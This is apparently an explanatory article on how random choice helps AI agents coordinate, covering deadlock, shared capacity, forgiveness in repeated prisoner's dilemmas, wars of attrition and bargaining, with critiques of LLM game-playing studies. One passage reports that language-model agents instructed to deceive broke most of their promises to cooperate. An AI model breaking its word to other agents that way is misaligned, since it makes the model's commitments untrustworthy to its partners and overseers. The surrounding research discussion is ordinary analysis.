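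Under the fixed order, even-numbered philosophers were told to start with the right fork and odd-numbered ones with the left. This produced more than two and a half times as many meals as the vague advice to wait, but it was also the least fair approach. Its fairness score of 0.41 is about what the group would get if two philosophers shared all the meals and three went without. A designer who chooses a fixed order for its speed may need to rotate the philosophers' numbers periodically.

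Talking helped the copies only when they had time to react to one another. In a single round they all announce their plans at once, so they can announce the same plan and then carry it out. After three rounds they had settled on different plans, but this took four to five times as many calls to the model.

Newer models still deadlocked in a second study by the same researchers, *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, June 2026). This time the five philosophers moved one after another, in an order that the program shuffled in each of five rounds. Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.2 deadlocked in 10 percent of 30 episodes, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 30 percent and GPT-5.4 in 53 percent. The rule changes make these figures hard to compare with the earlier ones, and the study had no random player as a baseline.

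Shuffling the order in which the philosophers act does not prevent deadlock, because it does not randomize which fork they take first. If every philosopher reaches for the left fork first, each finds it free whatever the order, and after one round everyone holds a left fork. If each tossed a coin to choose which fork to take first, the chance of this would fall to 1 in 16.

The second study also shows that a low deadlock rate can be a poor measure of success. Mistral-Small 24B deadlocked in only 17 percent of episodes, but its philosophers never ate at all. It still scored 0.827 on the researchers' formula, close to the 0.866 of Claude Opus 4.7, whose philosophers ate between two and three meals per episode. The formula awards a full point for avoiding deadlock and at most half a point for meals, so an agent that always waits would score well. Tests of a randomized policy should therefore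 count completed tasks as well as collisions, because agents that act rarely enough will almost never collide.

### Ranking agents by random number

If agents can each send even one message, they can put themselves in order. Each privately draws a random number and broadcasts it, and the agent with the highest number goes first. Everyone sees the same numbers, so everyone works out the same order. This fails only if two agents draw the same number.

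The chance that all the agents draw different numbers follows the same formula as for agents who pick targets at random, but a designer can have as many numbers as needed, since *k* random bits give 2^*k* of them. When sixteen agents each pick one of sixteen bugs at random, they almost never all pick different ones. If they draw 8-bit numbers instead, the numbers all differ 62 percent of the time, and with 32-bit numbers, at least two agents draw the same number only about once in 36 million rounds. When the numbers all differ, the agents can hand out the bugs in order of rank without collision. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) gives the rule that the range of numbers should be much larger than the square of the number of agents. The agents therefore need to know roughly how many of them there are, and must accept a small chance of electing two leaders.

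Agents don't have to broadcast their numbers to everyone directly. In a ring where each agent can only pass messages to the next, every agent sends out its number and forwards only numbers higher than any it has seen. The agent whose own number comes back to it is the leader. With sixteen agents, this takes 136 messages if the numbers are in the worst order, but about 54 on average if they are random, because most low numbers reach an agent with a higher one after a few steps.

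Patil and colleagues built this kind of ranking into a neural network design called Diamond Attention. Attention is the part of a network that determines how much weight to give each piece of its input. The agents draw new numbers at every time step, and each ignores every agent with a lower number, so the agent with the highest number looks only at the task and the one with the lowest takes all its teammates into account. Although all the agents run the same network, their inputs differ, so they can learn to take different roles.

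Ranked agents always succeeded when two players had to choose different actions, and also when three players had to do so with three actions. In the three-player game, networks whose agents chose simultaneously without a ranking succeeded 22 percent of the time when they sampled from their probabilities. This matches the 2/9 success rate that independent draws allow. When these agents took their most likely action instead, they always failed because they all chose the same one. One network without a random ranking also succeeded every time, because its agents decide one after another in a fixed order.

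The ranking did not always carry over to new conditions, however. When the researchers trained two agents on a game with three actions and then added a third agent, the ranked team never succeeded, while unranked teams that chose simultaneously still succeeded 22 percent of the time by sampling. Apparently, a network trained on only two ranks had not learned what the third should do. Training also failed to produce a working policy for five players, because random play so rarely earned a reward that the agents had little to learn from.

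In the simulated battles, the ranking let agents cope with a larger battle than they had trained on. But in the battles they had trained on, ranked agents won only 83 percent of the time, against 100 percent for unranked agents. Dropout, a form of unstructured noise that randomly switches off parts of a network, failed to replace the ranking. It makes agents less predictable but, unlike a public ranking, does not let them know what their teammates will do.

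A programmer can avoid the failures in learning by writing the rule by hand. An instruction such as "sort the numbers and take the task that matches your rank" works for any number of agents. If the agents already have names or ID numbers, they can sort those instead, and a random ranking is then needed only to share the good and bad positions fairly over time.

### Sharing a limited capacity

In many systems, several agents can use a resource at once, but not all of them. For example, a server may handle 60 requests at a time when 100 agents want to use it. The agents then only need to keep the total within the limit, and do not need to form a complete order.

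Suppose *N* agents share a resource with capacity *C*, and each requests it with probability *p*. The average demand is *Np*. If the agents draw independently, the variance of demand, which measures its spread around that average, is *Np*(1 − *p*), because each agent contributes *p*(1 − *p*).

If the agents tend to request at the same moments, demand varies more. Let *r* be the correlation between any two agents' requests, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always do the same. There are *N*(*N* − 1) ordered pairs of agents, and each adds *rp*(1 − *p*) to the variance. The total becomes

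*Np*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*N* − 1)*r*]

With 100 agents, a correlation of only 0.1 multiplies the variance by 10.9. The next table gives the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) and the chance of an overload when each agent requests half the time. The chances come from the normal approximation, which treats demand as a bell curve.

| Agents and capacity | Correlation | Average demand | Standard deviation | Chance of overload |
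|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 agents, capacity 60 | 0 | 50 | 5 | 2% |
| 100 agents, capacity 60 | 0.1 | 50 | 16.5 | 26% |
| 10,000 agents, capacity 6,000 | 0 | 5,000 | 50 | practically 0 |
| 10,000 agents, capacity 6,000 | 0.1 | 5,000 | 1,582 | 26% |

When agents draw independently, a larger fleet is safer, because individual choices average out. When they are correlated, this advantage disappears.

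A designer can compensate for correlation by lowering *p*, but this leaves more capacity unused. To bring the overload rate of the 100 correlated agents back to 2 percent, each agent would have to request only 29 percent of the time. Average use would then fall from 50 units to 29, out of a capacity of 60.

A safe choice of *p* keeps average demand about two standard deviations below capacity. Setting *p* to *C*/*N* is riskier because it makes average demand equal to capacity, and demand is above its average nearly half the time. For 100 agents and a capacity of 60, this gives *p* = 0.6 and an overload in 46 percent of rounds, even if all draws are independent.

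Independent draws also do not guarantee independent requests. Suppose every agent uses its own random number generator but sets *p* from the same news, at 0.7 on good days and 0.3 on bad days. Each still requests half the time on average, but the shared changes in *p* create a correlation of 0.16. The system overloads 98 percent of the time on good days and almost never on bad days, or 49 percent of the time overall. The normal approximation would give about 30 percent. A single controller that knows the total load can set *p* better than a hundred agents that each guess it from the same information.

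### Language models and the El Farol problem

The economist Brian Arthur posed the best-known version of this problem in 1994 and named it after a bar, El Farol. People decide each week whether to go to the bar, which is pleasant only if it is not too crowded. If everyone reasons the same way and predicts a quiet night, everyone goes and the prediction is wrong.

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) tested language models on this problem with three or four agents and a capacity of one or two. The agents could not communicate. In each of 30 to 100 rounds, they saw recent attendance and chose whether to go to the bar or stay away. An agent gained a point if it went and there was room, or if it stayed away and the bar was too full. Otherwise it lost a point.

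With four agents and a capacity of two, smaller models overloaded the bar in 53.8 percent of rounds and larger models in 72.5 percent. Agents that each go at random with probability *C*/*N* (capacity divided by the number of agents), here 1/2, would overload it in 5/16 of rounds, or 31.25 percent. With three agents and a capacity of one, the same rule gives 7/27, or 25.9 percent. In that setting, three large models told to be optimistic overloaded the bar in 89 percent of rounds, and three told to be cautious did so in 25 percent.

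Mori and Johnson attribute the overloads mainly to correlation, arguing that the models reason alike about the same history and therefore make the same choices. But the agents may just have gone too often. Four agents that decide independently would reach an overload rate of 53.8 percent if each went 64 percent of the time, and 72.5 percent if each went 74 percent of the time. The researchers' measure of diversity is consistent with this, since it was close to its maximum in the three-agent groups, which means that the agents' choices were nearly uncorrelated.

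The payoffs gave the models an incentive to go often. In the symmetric Nash equilibrium of the four-agent game, each agent goes with probability 0.65, where going and staying are equally likely to win, and the bar is overloaded in 57 percent of rounds. So the smaller models overloaded the bar slightly less than self-interested agents would in equilibrium, and only the larger models did clearly worse. The random baseline of 31.25 percent comes from agents that aim to match demand to capacity, which the models were not instructed to do. Mori and Johnson recognize that this aim and the instructed one require different probabilities, but they still use capacity matching as their standard.

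They also warn against reading much into the difference between smaller and larger models. Their 43 runs varied model size, the number of agents, capacity, the agents' personalities and the type of randomness all at once, and they report no confidence intervals for the two overload rates. The models were also old. The smaller ones included GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, and the larger ones included GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers note that the results may not hold for newer versions.

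Their overload rate of 72.5 percent is also hard to reconcile with their other results. Four agents overload a capacity of two only when at least three of them go, so at that rate the average agent would take part in an overload in at least 54 percent of rounds. But 19 of the 20 agents in the large-model runs with four agents fell into a group whose members did so in only 21 percent of rounds on average. Both figures can be right only if the 72.5 percent comes partly from other runs.

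Some runs added randomness by reversing an agent's choice 15 percent of the time. This varied the agents' actions more than sampling at a temperature of 0.7 did, but it could not correct a tendency to use the shared resource too often. Random choice protects a resource only if agents use it with the right probability. With these reversals, three agents that always choose to use a resource with a capacity of one would still overload it in 94 percent of rounds.

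None of the 154 agents settled into going at a steady rate near *C*/*N*. About a quarter of them rarely went, and their longest stretch without getting in averaged 73.5 rounds. Such an agent causes few overloads, but whatever depends on it gets nothing. Mori and Johnson recommend letting the language model choose the policy, including the probability, and leaving each choice to a random draw. The draw should come from an external randomizer, because language models are poor at drawing fairly.

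A schedule does better than any of these methods if the agents have numbers or a coordinator. In the four-agent game, two agents can go in one round and the other two in the next. The bar is then always exactly full, two agents gain a point in every round, and none can gain by breaking the schedule. If the agents draw independently with probability 1/2, an average of 1.25 win per round. For 100 agents and a capacity of 60, a schedule can fill all 60 places every time, while independent draws with a 2 percent risk of overload fill about 50. Random requests are still better when agents come and go too quickly to keep a schedule up to date, or when running a coordinator would take more resources than the ten extra places are worth.

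## Forgiving at random to end retaliation

Chance can also help agents that have different goals and interact repeatedly. Suppose two companies' agents ask each other for data every day, and each can answer or refuse. If their payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, answering is cooperation and refusing is defection. Because the game repeats, each agent can respond to the other's earlier choices, so cooperating can be in each agent's own interest. The usual payoffs per round are 3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for a lone defector, whose partner gets 0.

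Tit-for-tat, the best-known strategy for the repeated game, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. It won both computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod held around 1980. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod’s second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) reran the second tournament 25,000 times with the surviving programs, and tit-for-tat won about 63 percent of the reruns. But the original tournaments had no noise, meaning no program made a move by accident.

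### How one mistake becomes a feud

Suppose two tit-for-tat players have been cooperating, and in round 3 a network fault makes A refuse a request it meant to answer.

| Round | A | B | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | cooperates | cooperates | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | defects by mistake | cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | cooperates | defects | 0 | 5 |
| 5 | defects | cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | cooperates | defects | 0 | 5 |

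In round 4, B copies A's defection while A copies B's cooperation. They swap roles in every later round, so each averages 2.5 instead of 3. A second mistake can restore cooperation, if the player due to defect cooperates instead. But if the player due to cooperate defects by mistake, both will defect from then on.

If such mistakes keep happening at random, two tit-for-tat players spend a quarter of a long game in each of the four combinations of moves. They average 2.25 points a round each, the same as two players who toss a fair coin every round. Making mistakes rarer doesn't help in the long run, because fewer feuds start, but those that do last longer. *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (Molander, 1985) found that tit-for-tat's performance "deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low noise levels".

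### How often to forgive

Molander's remedy was to add some unconditional generosity, and he showed that this need not expose a player to exploitation. Generous tit-for-tat always returns cooperation, and after the other player defects it still cooperates with a set probability *q*. In 1992, according to the philosopher Patrick Grim, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund simulated populations in which successful strategies spread. When players made random errors, generous tit-for-tat eventually prevailed over the plain version.

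The standard forgiveness probability is the smaller of two limits. Let *T* be the payoff for defecting alone, *R* for mutual cooperation, *P* for mutual defection and *S* for cooperating alone. The limits are

1 − (*T* − *R*)/(*R* − *S*) and (*R* − *P*)/(*T* − *P*)

The first limit keeps a partner from benefiting from a single defection. Defecting gains the partner 5 − 3 = 2 in that round. The forgiver then retaliates with probability 1 − *q*, and if it does, the partner gets 0 in the next round instead of 3. The expected loss, 3(1 − *q*), must be at least 2, so *q* can be at most 1/3.

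The second limit applies to a partner that always defects. That partner gets 5 when the forgiver cooperates and 1 otherwise, so its average of 1 + 4*q* doesn't exceed the 3 from mutual cooperation as long as *q* is at most 1/2. The first limit, 1/3, is lower, so *q* has to stay within it. At exactly 1/3 a single defection breaks even, so a designer who wants the defection to lose points should set *q* slightly lower.

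These limits assume a game with no foreseeable end. If another round follows each one only with probability *w*, a partner who defects may escape retaliation because the game ends first. The first limit then becomes 1 − (*T* − *R*)/(*w*(*R* − *S*)), which is 26 percent when *w* is 0.9 and 11 percent when it is 0.75. When *w* is below 2/3, a single defection pays even against plain tit-for-tat.

### What forgiveness buys and costs

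When *q* is 1/3, a mistake leads to two retaliations on average. The first happens with probability 2/3, the second with 2/3 × 2/3, and so on, and these probabilities add up to 2. One time in three there is no retaliation, and the chance of ten or more is under 2 percent. The pair earns 5 points instead of 6 in the round with the mistake and in each round with a retaliation, so it loses 3 points on average. After the same mistake, two plain tit-for-tat players together lose a point every round until another mistake occurs.

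Forgiving at random hurts a player whose partner never cooperates. Against a constant defector, the forgiver gets 0 in a third of rounds and 1 in the rest, averaging 2/3, while plain tit-for-tat gets 1 in every round after the first. The defector averages 7/3 per round, more than the 1 it would get from plain tit-for-tat but less than the 3 it could get by cooperating.

A lower probability of forgiving reduces this loss but prolongs retaliation. An agent that forgives one defection in ten loses only a tenth of a point per round to a constant defector, but two such agents retaliate nine times on average after a mistake.

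### Why a fixed schedule is weaker

A partner can exploit forgiveness that follows a fixed schedule, such as always cooperating in every third round. If it knows the schedule, it can defect in the round just before each scheduled cooperation without facing retaliation. It then earns 5, 3 and 3 in every three rounds, an average of 11/3, while the forgiver averages 2.

Forgiving defections at random is harder to exploit than forgiving every third one. A partner gains 2 by defecting and then loses 3 if it is punished. If every third defection is forgiven, a partner that deliberately defects three times loses 1 on each of the first two and gains 2 on the third, so it only breaks even. But if the first two were accidents, it has already been punished for them and knows it can defect again without punishment. If each defection is instead forgiven at random with a probability below 1/3, every deliberate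 defection loses on average, unless the partner can predict the draw.

When two agents both use the counting rule honestly, one mistake leads to exactly four retaliations before cooperation resumes. Randomness is therefore useful only if the partner might exploit a fixed schedule. If an operator controls both agents and trusts them fully, the agents don't need to retaliate.

### Two rivals that don't use chance

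Contrite tit-for-tat lets an agent accept a punishment it has earned. Players keep track of each other's standing. A player loses good standing by defecting without provocation and regains it by cooperating. It defects when it is in good standing and its opponent is not, which doesn't affect its own standing, and otherwise cooperates. If A defects by mistake, B retaliates in the next round while A cooperates. This restores A's standing, and both cooperate from then on.

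Win-stay lose-shift, also called Pavlov, repeats its last move if that move earned 5 or 3 and switches if it earned 1 or 0. After the mistake, A has earned 5, so it defects again, and B has earned 0, so it switches to defection. Each then gets 1, so both switch back to cooperation.

The next table compares two players that use the same strategy and make accidental moves at a steady rate. The last two columns give the long-run payoffs against a player that always defects, when neither player makes mistakes.

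| Strategy | Cost of one mistake to the pair | Average payoff, 1% errors | Average payoff, 10% errors | Own payoff against a defector | Defector's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1 per round, without end | 2.25 | 2.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Generous, *q* = 1/3 | 3 on average | 2.97 | 2.74 | 0.67 | 2.33 |
| Contrite | 2 | 2.98 | 2.81 | 1 | 1 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 5 | 2.95 | 2.60 | 0.5 | 3 |

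Contrite tit-for-tat does at least as well as random forgiveness on every measure here, and it gives a defector nothing extra. But it needs both players to agree on who defected. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997) note in *The logic of contrition* that it recovers well from mistakes in carrying out a move but is vulnerable to errors in perception. Suppose A answers a request, but B never receives the answer and retaliates because it thinks A refused. A knows it answered, so it treats B's move as an unprovoked defection and retaliates too. The two then take turns retaliating, as plain tit-for-tat players do. Random forgiveness ends this feud as easily as any other. A shared log of what each agent sent also ends it, since both agents can then agree on whose move went wrong.

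How well contrition works also depends on the partner's strategy. Against plain tit-for-tat, a contrite agent can end a feud only if its own mistake started it. Win-stay lose-shift does worse, because after a mistake it and a tit-for-tat partner fall into a three-round cycle in which each averages only 2 per round. A generous agent can end a feud with a tit-for-tat partner whoever started it, after four or five retaliations on average when *q* is 1/3.

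This fits the results of Wu and Axelrod (1995), who added noise to Axelrod's second tournament. They found that generous tit-for-tat was highly effective against players that had not adapted to noise, and that contrite tit-for-tat was better against players that had. In *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory*, Axelrod (2000) reports that both strategies did well in the noisy tournament, but win-stay lose-shift did not, even in a generous version.

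Other fixed rules can also cope with noise. When Knight and colleagues reran the second tournament with 1 percent of moves reversed, an entry by Otto Borufsen finished tenth, ahead of tit-for-tat. Borufsen's entry mostly plays tit-for-tat, but it has rules for breaking out of mutual and alternating defection, and it starts defecting if its partner seems random or mostly hostile. The comparison is not entirely fair to the other entries, since their designers had no reason to prepare for errors.

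An operator who controls both agents and can give them a shared record should therefore choose contrition. Random forgiveness is better when the partner is a stranger or the record is unreliable, as long as the agent can tolerate an occasional unanswered defection.

### How language models respond to a defection

Language models have often been less forgiving than these strategies. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 and other models played repeated two-player games. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 kept defecting after its partner had defected just once. Newer models can be almost as strict. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of cooperation in social dilemmas, found that models defected 80 to 100 percent of the time against players that had defected in the previous round.

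In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku in tournaments alongside scripted strategies. After each of five phases, the strategies that scored well gained copies and the others lost them. The table shows how often three of these models cooperated right after a round in which they cooperated and their partner defected. In all three tournaments, each match had a 10 percent chance of ending after every round.

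| Tournament | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models and ten scripted strategies | 15.5% | 3.4% | did not play |
| The same, with a random player added in each phase | 23.4% | 11.0% | did not play |
| Three models, one scripted strategy and a random player | 47.3% | 9.1% | 62.6% |

For a match of this length, the safe limit on forgiveness is about 26 percent of defections. If Claude 3 Haiku forgave 62.6 percent whatever its partner did, a partner could profit by defecting regularly. But these figures are averages over many opponents, and a model that sees the history can stop forgiving a partner that keeps defecting. Claude 3 Haiku did reasonably well in its tournament, rising from four of the twenty copies to five. Gemini rose from four to six, while GPT-4o mini fell to three.

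Payne and Alloui-Cros's view that the models adapted to the random player's noise by becoming more forgiving is doubtful. The random player cooperated half the time whatever its partner did, so always defecting was the best response to it, averaging 3 points per round compared with 1.5 for cooperating. Forgiveness helps when a partner that would otherwise cooperate defects by mistake, and this tournament had no such mistakes. The mix of surviving opponents also changed, which could have raised the models' average forgiveness by itself. The researchers ran each tournament only once.

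### Experiments with real errors

Two experiments from 2026 did reverse moves at random. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) asked GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, which the models then turned into programs. The programs played 1,000-round matches, either without errors or with a 10 percent chance that each move would flip. Zúñiga Bolívar used the scores to simulate populations of twelve agents, starting with four of each type. In these simulations, higher-scoring types tended to spread until one took over.

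Errors helped the aggressive strategies in all twelve combinations of model and prompt. The average share of populations taken over by aggressive agents rose from 13 percent without errors to 29 percent with them. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the simplest prompt, it rose from 2 to 24 percent. These increases would make sense if many of the cooperative programs could not recover from mistakes, but the takeover rates alone cannot show which part of a program failed.

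In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) had copies of Gemma 3 12B choose every move themselves for 30 rounds, and flipped 10 percent of the moves. In one game without messages, an agent defected in round 6 to probe its opponent. The two then reacted to each other's last moves out of step, much like tit-for-tat players taking turns to retaliate, and from about round 20 both defected until the end.

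In other games, each agent could send the other one sentence per round. When agents had no instruction to be kind or deceptive, these messages raised their chance of returning to cooperation after mutual defection from 9 to 22 percent. Messaging thus worked as a non-random alternative to random forgiveness, but the agents were still less forgiving than a generous tit-for-tat player with *q* = 1/3.

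The agents may have had good reason for this. They were told that each round had a 70 percent chance of being followed by another, although every game lasted 30 rounds. With a 70 percent chance, an agent can safely forgive at most about 5 percent of the time, even before accounting for the flipped moves. To test forgiveness, experimenters should therefore tell agents to expect a game long enough to make it worthwhile.

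Messages also gave agents a new way to deceive, and those instructed to do so broke 84 percent of their promises to cooperate. Random forgiveness avoids this weakness because it doesn't require an agent to believe its partner, and the designer can limit in advance how much a liar can gain.

None of these experiments told a model to forgive with a set probability. Payne and Alloui-Cros used generous tit-for-tat, with a 10 percent forgiveness rate, only as a scripted opponent, as did *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026). Zúñiga Bolívar had models write programs that could have included a random draw, but the instructions specified an attitude rather than a forgiveness rate. The experiments therefore don't show whether a model told to forgive one time in three would keep to that rate, or would forgive more often after a polite message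 and less often after repeated defections.

A designer can have the model judge whether the partner defected, then have a few lines of ordinary code draw a random number to decide whether to retaliate. The code can also record each draw, which makes it possible to check whether the agent forgives at its stated rate.

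## Standoffs over a prize: random quitting and random refusal

Forgiveness ends a feud because both agents gain once they cooperate again. It can't settle a dispute over something only one of them can have, because the agent that gives way gets nothing. Suppose agents from two companies both want the last free slot on a machine. The booking system won't confirm either request until one agent withdraws, and waiting delays their other work.

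Game theorists call this a war of attrition. The biologist Maynard Smith (1974) introduced it in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts* to explain how animals settle disputes by display rather than fighting. The animal that continues longer wins, and both lose the time they spent.

### Quitting at a constant rate

Suppose the prize is worth *V* to each agent, and each loses *c* per minute of waiting. No fixed quitting time is stable. If both plan to quit after ten minutes, either would gain by staying a moment longer. And if each would lose more than *V*/2 over the planned wait, quitting at once is better than waiting for an even chance at the prize.

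Suppose instead that B quits at a constant random rate *λ*, so that its chance of quitting in a short interval *dt* is *λ dt*. If A waits through that interval, it pays *c dt* and wins *V* with probability *λ dt*. A is willing either to wait or to quit only if these are equal:

*λV* = *c*, so *λ* = *c*/*V*

The same holds for B. If the prize is worth 100 and each agent loses 5 per minute, each quits with a probability of about 5 percent per minute. Geritz (2011), in *Evolution and the Theory of Games*, proves that this is the game's only evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning that no rare alternative can spread in a population that uses it.

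Since either agent may quit, the standoff ends at rate 2*c*/*V* and lasts *V*/(2*c*) on average, here ten minutes. Together the agents pay 2*c* per minute, so on average they spend *V*, the full value of the prize. Each agent's expected net gain is therefore zero, the same as if it quit at once. On average, the winner ends up 50 ahead and the loser 50 behind. In 14 percent of standoffs, even the winner pays more than the prize is worth.

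An agent can safely announce its quitting rate, but not the quitting time it has drawn. If A truthfully says that it will leave after eight minutes, B will wait nine. Maynard Smith adds that unverifiable announcements are useless, because everyone would claim to be ready to wait forever. Geritz notes that the model is limited because its players learn nothing during the contest. In reality, a player about to give up may stay if it sees its rival tiring. The calculation is therefore unreliable for an agent whose rival can see its remaining budget.

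A rival that never quits makes no profit on average against an agent that quits at random at this rate. The rival waits an average of 20 minutes, paying 100 to win 100. The agent also pays 100 on average but wins nothing.

### Cheaper ways to decide who gets the prize

If the agents toss one shared coin at the start and the loser leaves, each expects *V*/2, or 50. Maynard Smith writes that rational beings would agree to do this. The loser has a reason to comply, because the winner will now stay and further waiting would be wasted. Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson (1988), in *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information*, show that such games also have equilibria in which one player concedes immediately, and the coin determines which player that is. Tossing the coin still helps after ten minutes of waiting, since neither agent can recover what it has already lost. Both agents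 need to trust the toss.

A fixed rule such as first come, first served also gives each agent 50 on average, if each comes first half the time. If the rest of the population follows the rule, an agent that ignores it and quits at random gets less than 37 on average. Maynard Smith shows that the rule is stable even when arriving first gives no advantage in a contest. He cites an experiment in which a male hamadryas baboon avoided conflict with another male that had already spent 15 minutes with a female. When the experimenter reversed the males' roles with a different female, the other male gave way.

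An operator who controls both agents but can't give them a shared coin or a rule can have them quit sooner.

| Each agent's quitting rate | Average standoff | Total cost to the pair | Each expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 per minute (equilibrium) | 10 minutes | 100 | 0 |
| 0.1 per minute | 5 minutes | 50 | 25 |
| 0.5 per minute | 1 minute | 10 | 45 |
| One shared coin toss | none | 0 | 50 |

As in the file game, quitting rates that give the pair a higher total than the selfish equilibrium are stable only if both agents care about that total. A selfish agent whose partner quits at a rate of 0.5 would outwait it, for an expected payoff of 90.

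Equilibrium mixing works even worse when the agents value the prize differently. Each agent's quitting rate has to make the other willing to mix, so it depends on how much the other values the prize. If the slot is worth 100 to A and 50 to B, A quits at a rate of 0.1 per minute and B at 0.05. A therefore wins only a third of the time, although it values the slot twice as much.

If each agent knows only its own value, it doesn't need to randomize. Nalebuff and Riley (1985) describe equilibria without random choice for competitors that look identical to each other. Each waits for a time that depends on its own value, so the agent that values the prize more wins. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 100, the winner's value averages 67, but a standard result from auction theory implies that the pair loses an average of 33 by waiting, which leaves 33. A coin toss gives the prize to an agent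 whose value averages 50, and nothing is lost by waiting.

Nalebuff and Riley also find that a visible difference between the players, even one that doesn't affect payoffs, can sustain very unequal behavior. A rule that always favors the same company's agent could therefore be as stable as a fair one, so operators should check who benefits from the rule.

The rate *c*/*V* applies only if waiting is costly. *A Reverse War of Attrition* (Stańczak and Struski, 2026) analyzes a game in which waiting earns money but the last to act pays a penalty. For example, two shops may each delay a price rise while they sell old stock. In the equilibrium the paper constructs, each player still chooses its date at random, but from a different distribution, which depends on how fast the stock runs down.

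### The dollar auction and the evidence from language models

In 1971 the economist Martin Shubik described an auction for a dollar in which the second-highest bidder also pays. Suppose the bids stand at $2.00 and $1.99. The lower bidder loses $1.99 if it stops, but only $1.01 if it bids $2.01 and wins. The other bidder then faces the same choice.

*On the Rationality of Escalation* (2009) shows that in a dollar auction, one bidder always stopping and the other always continuing is an equilibrium, and that it remains one from any later point in the auction. *Bubbles are rational* (2013) rejects the view that the only equilibrium is for nobody to bid. If nobody else will ever bid, a single small bid wins the dollar.

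Random quitting is another equilibrium. Suppose bids start at 5 cents and rise by 5 cents. To stay in, a bidder must add 10 cents to its own last bid, so continuing breaks even if the rival then quits with probability 10 percent. If both bidders quit with that probability at each turn after the first bid, the auctioneer collects an average of 95 cents over an average of ten bids. Bidding passes a dollar in about 12 percent of auctions.

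At a hackathon in October 2023, Broadley and Huang ran this auction 50 times with two copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo that could message each other (*Exploring multi-agent interactions in the dollar auction*). Twenty games never finished, mostly because the agents kept talking without bidding. In the other 30, the agents rarely bid above a dollar, which Broadley and Huang contrast with human behavior. But with random quitting at the equilibrium rate, bids would pass a dollar in only about four of 30 auctions, so the agents may have done no better than random quitters. The agents could have made money if one had bid 5 cents, the other had declined to bid, and they had shared the remaining 95 cents. Broadley and Huang read 11 of the conversations, in which six pairs tried to split the winnings and two succeeded.

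There is little newer evidence. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), a review of fifteen studies that compare language models with people in strategic games, reports that no such comparison has been published for all-pay auctions, in which losing bidders also pay. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested the open-weight model gpt-oss-120B for a sunk-cost effect, the tendency to continue because of what one has already spent, and found none under any of twelve conditions. This removes one common explanation for escalation, but a bidder that ignores past spending can still be trapped into raising its bid because it would rather lose $1.01 than $1.99.

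In *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs*, Huh and Mohapatra (2025) tested the war of attrition with copies of Gemma 3 12B. The prize was worth 5. Waiting reduced a player's payoff by 2 in the first step and by half the previous amount in each later step. Before fine-tuning, the copies often surrendered together even when they could communicate, so none got the prize. After fine-tuning, mutual surrenders fell to zero and one-sided surrenders became more common.

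This test is weak evidence about ordinary standoffs, because the total penalty for waiting forever would have been less than 4, and the later steps added almost nothing to it. The program also stopped any game still running at step 30 and recorded it as a mutual surrender, and it treated invalid answers as decisions to continue, so some of the late "surrenders" were probably games in which neither copy gave way. The training was meant to teach equilibrium play in general and did not give the copies a quitting rate.

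The same models also struggled in a one-round game of chicken. Neither fine-tuning nor several rounds of messages got them to agree reliably on who would yield. They agreed reliably only after a separately trained model added instructions to their prompts.

### Accepting an unfair offer just rarely enough

Agents can also get stuck over how to divide a gain. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a split of 10, and a responder accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder known to accept everything will get offers of 1, but one that refuses everything below 5 gets nothing from a proposer who thinks 4.99 is fair.

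The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a middle course in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013). He advises agents to accept an unfair bargain only if the other side also does worse than it would under a fair one. In his example, each side gets 8 without a deal, and the agent thinks a fair deal gives each 12. The other side thinks it deserves 13, which would leave the agent 11. The agent should refuse that split, but it can accept a deal that gives it 10 and the other side 11. The other side then gets 1 less than it would under the deal the agent considers fair, so nobody has a reason to exaggerate what they deserve.

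That version involves no chance. In *Ultimatum Game*, a page on the website Arbital, Yudkowsky (2016) applies the principle to offers that the responder can only accept or refuse. If the responder thinks a fair share for the proposer is 5, and the proposer would keep a larger amount *k*, the responder accepts with probability just under 5/*k*. The proposer then expects just under 5, however much more than 5 it tries to keep. Yudkowsky suggests setting the probability to 5/*k* raised to the power 1.01.

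| Offer to the responder | Chance of acceptance | Proposer expects | Responder expects | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 83% | 4.99 | 3.33 | 1.68 |
| 3 | 71% | 4.98 | 2.14 | 2.88 |
| 2 | 62% | 4.98 | 1.24 | 3.78 |
| 1 | 55% | 4.97 | 0.55 | 4.48 |

If a responder always accepted the offer of 4 out of 10, the proposer would get 6 and no value would be lost. If it always refused, both would get nothing.

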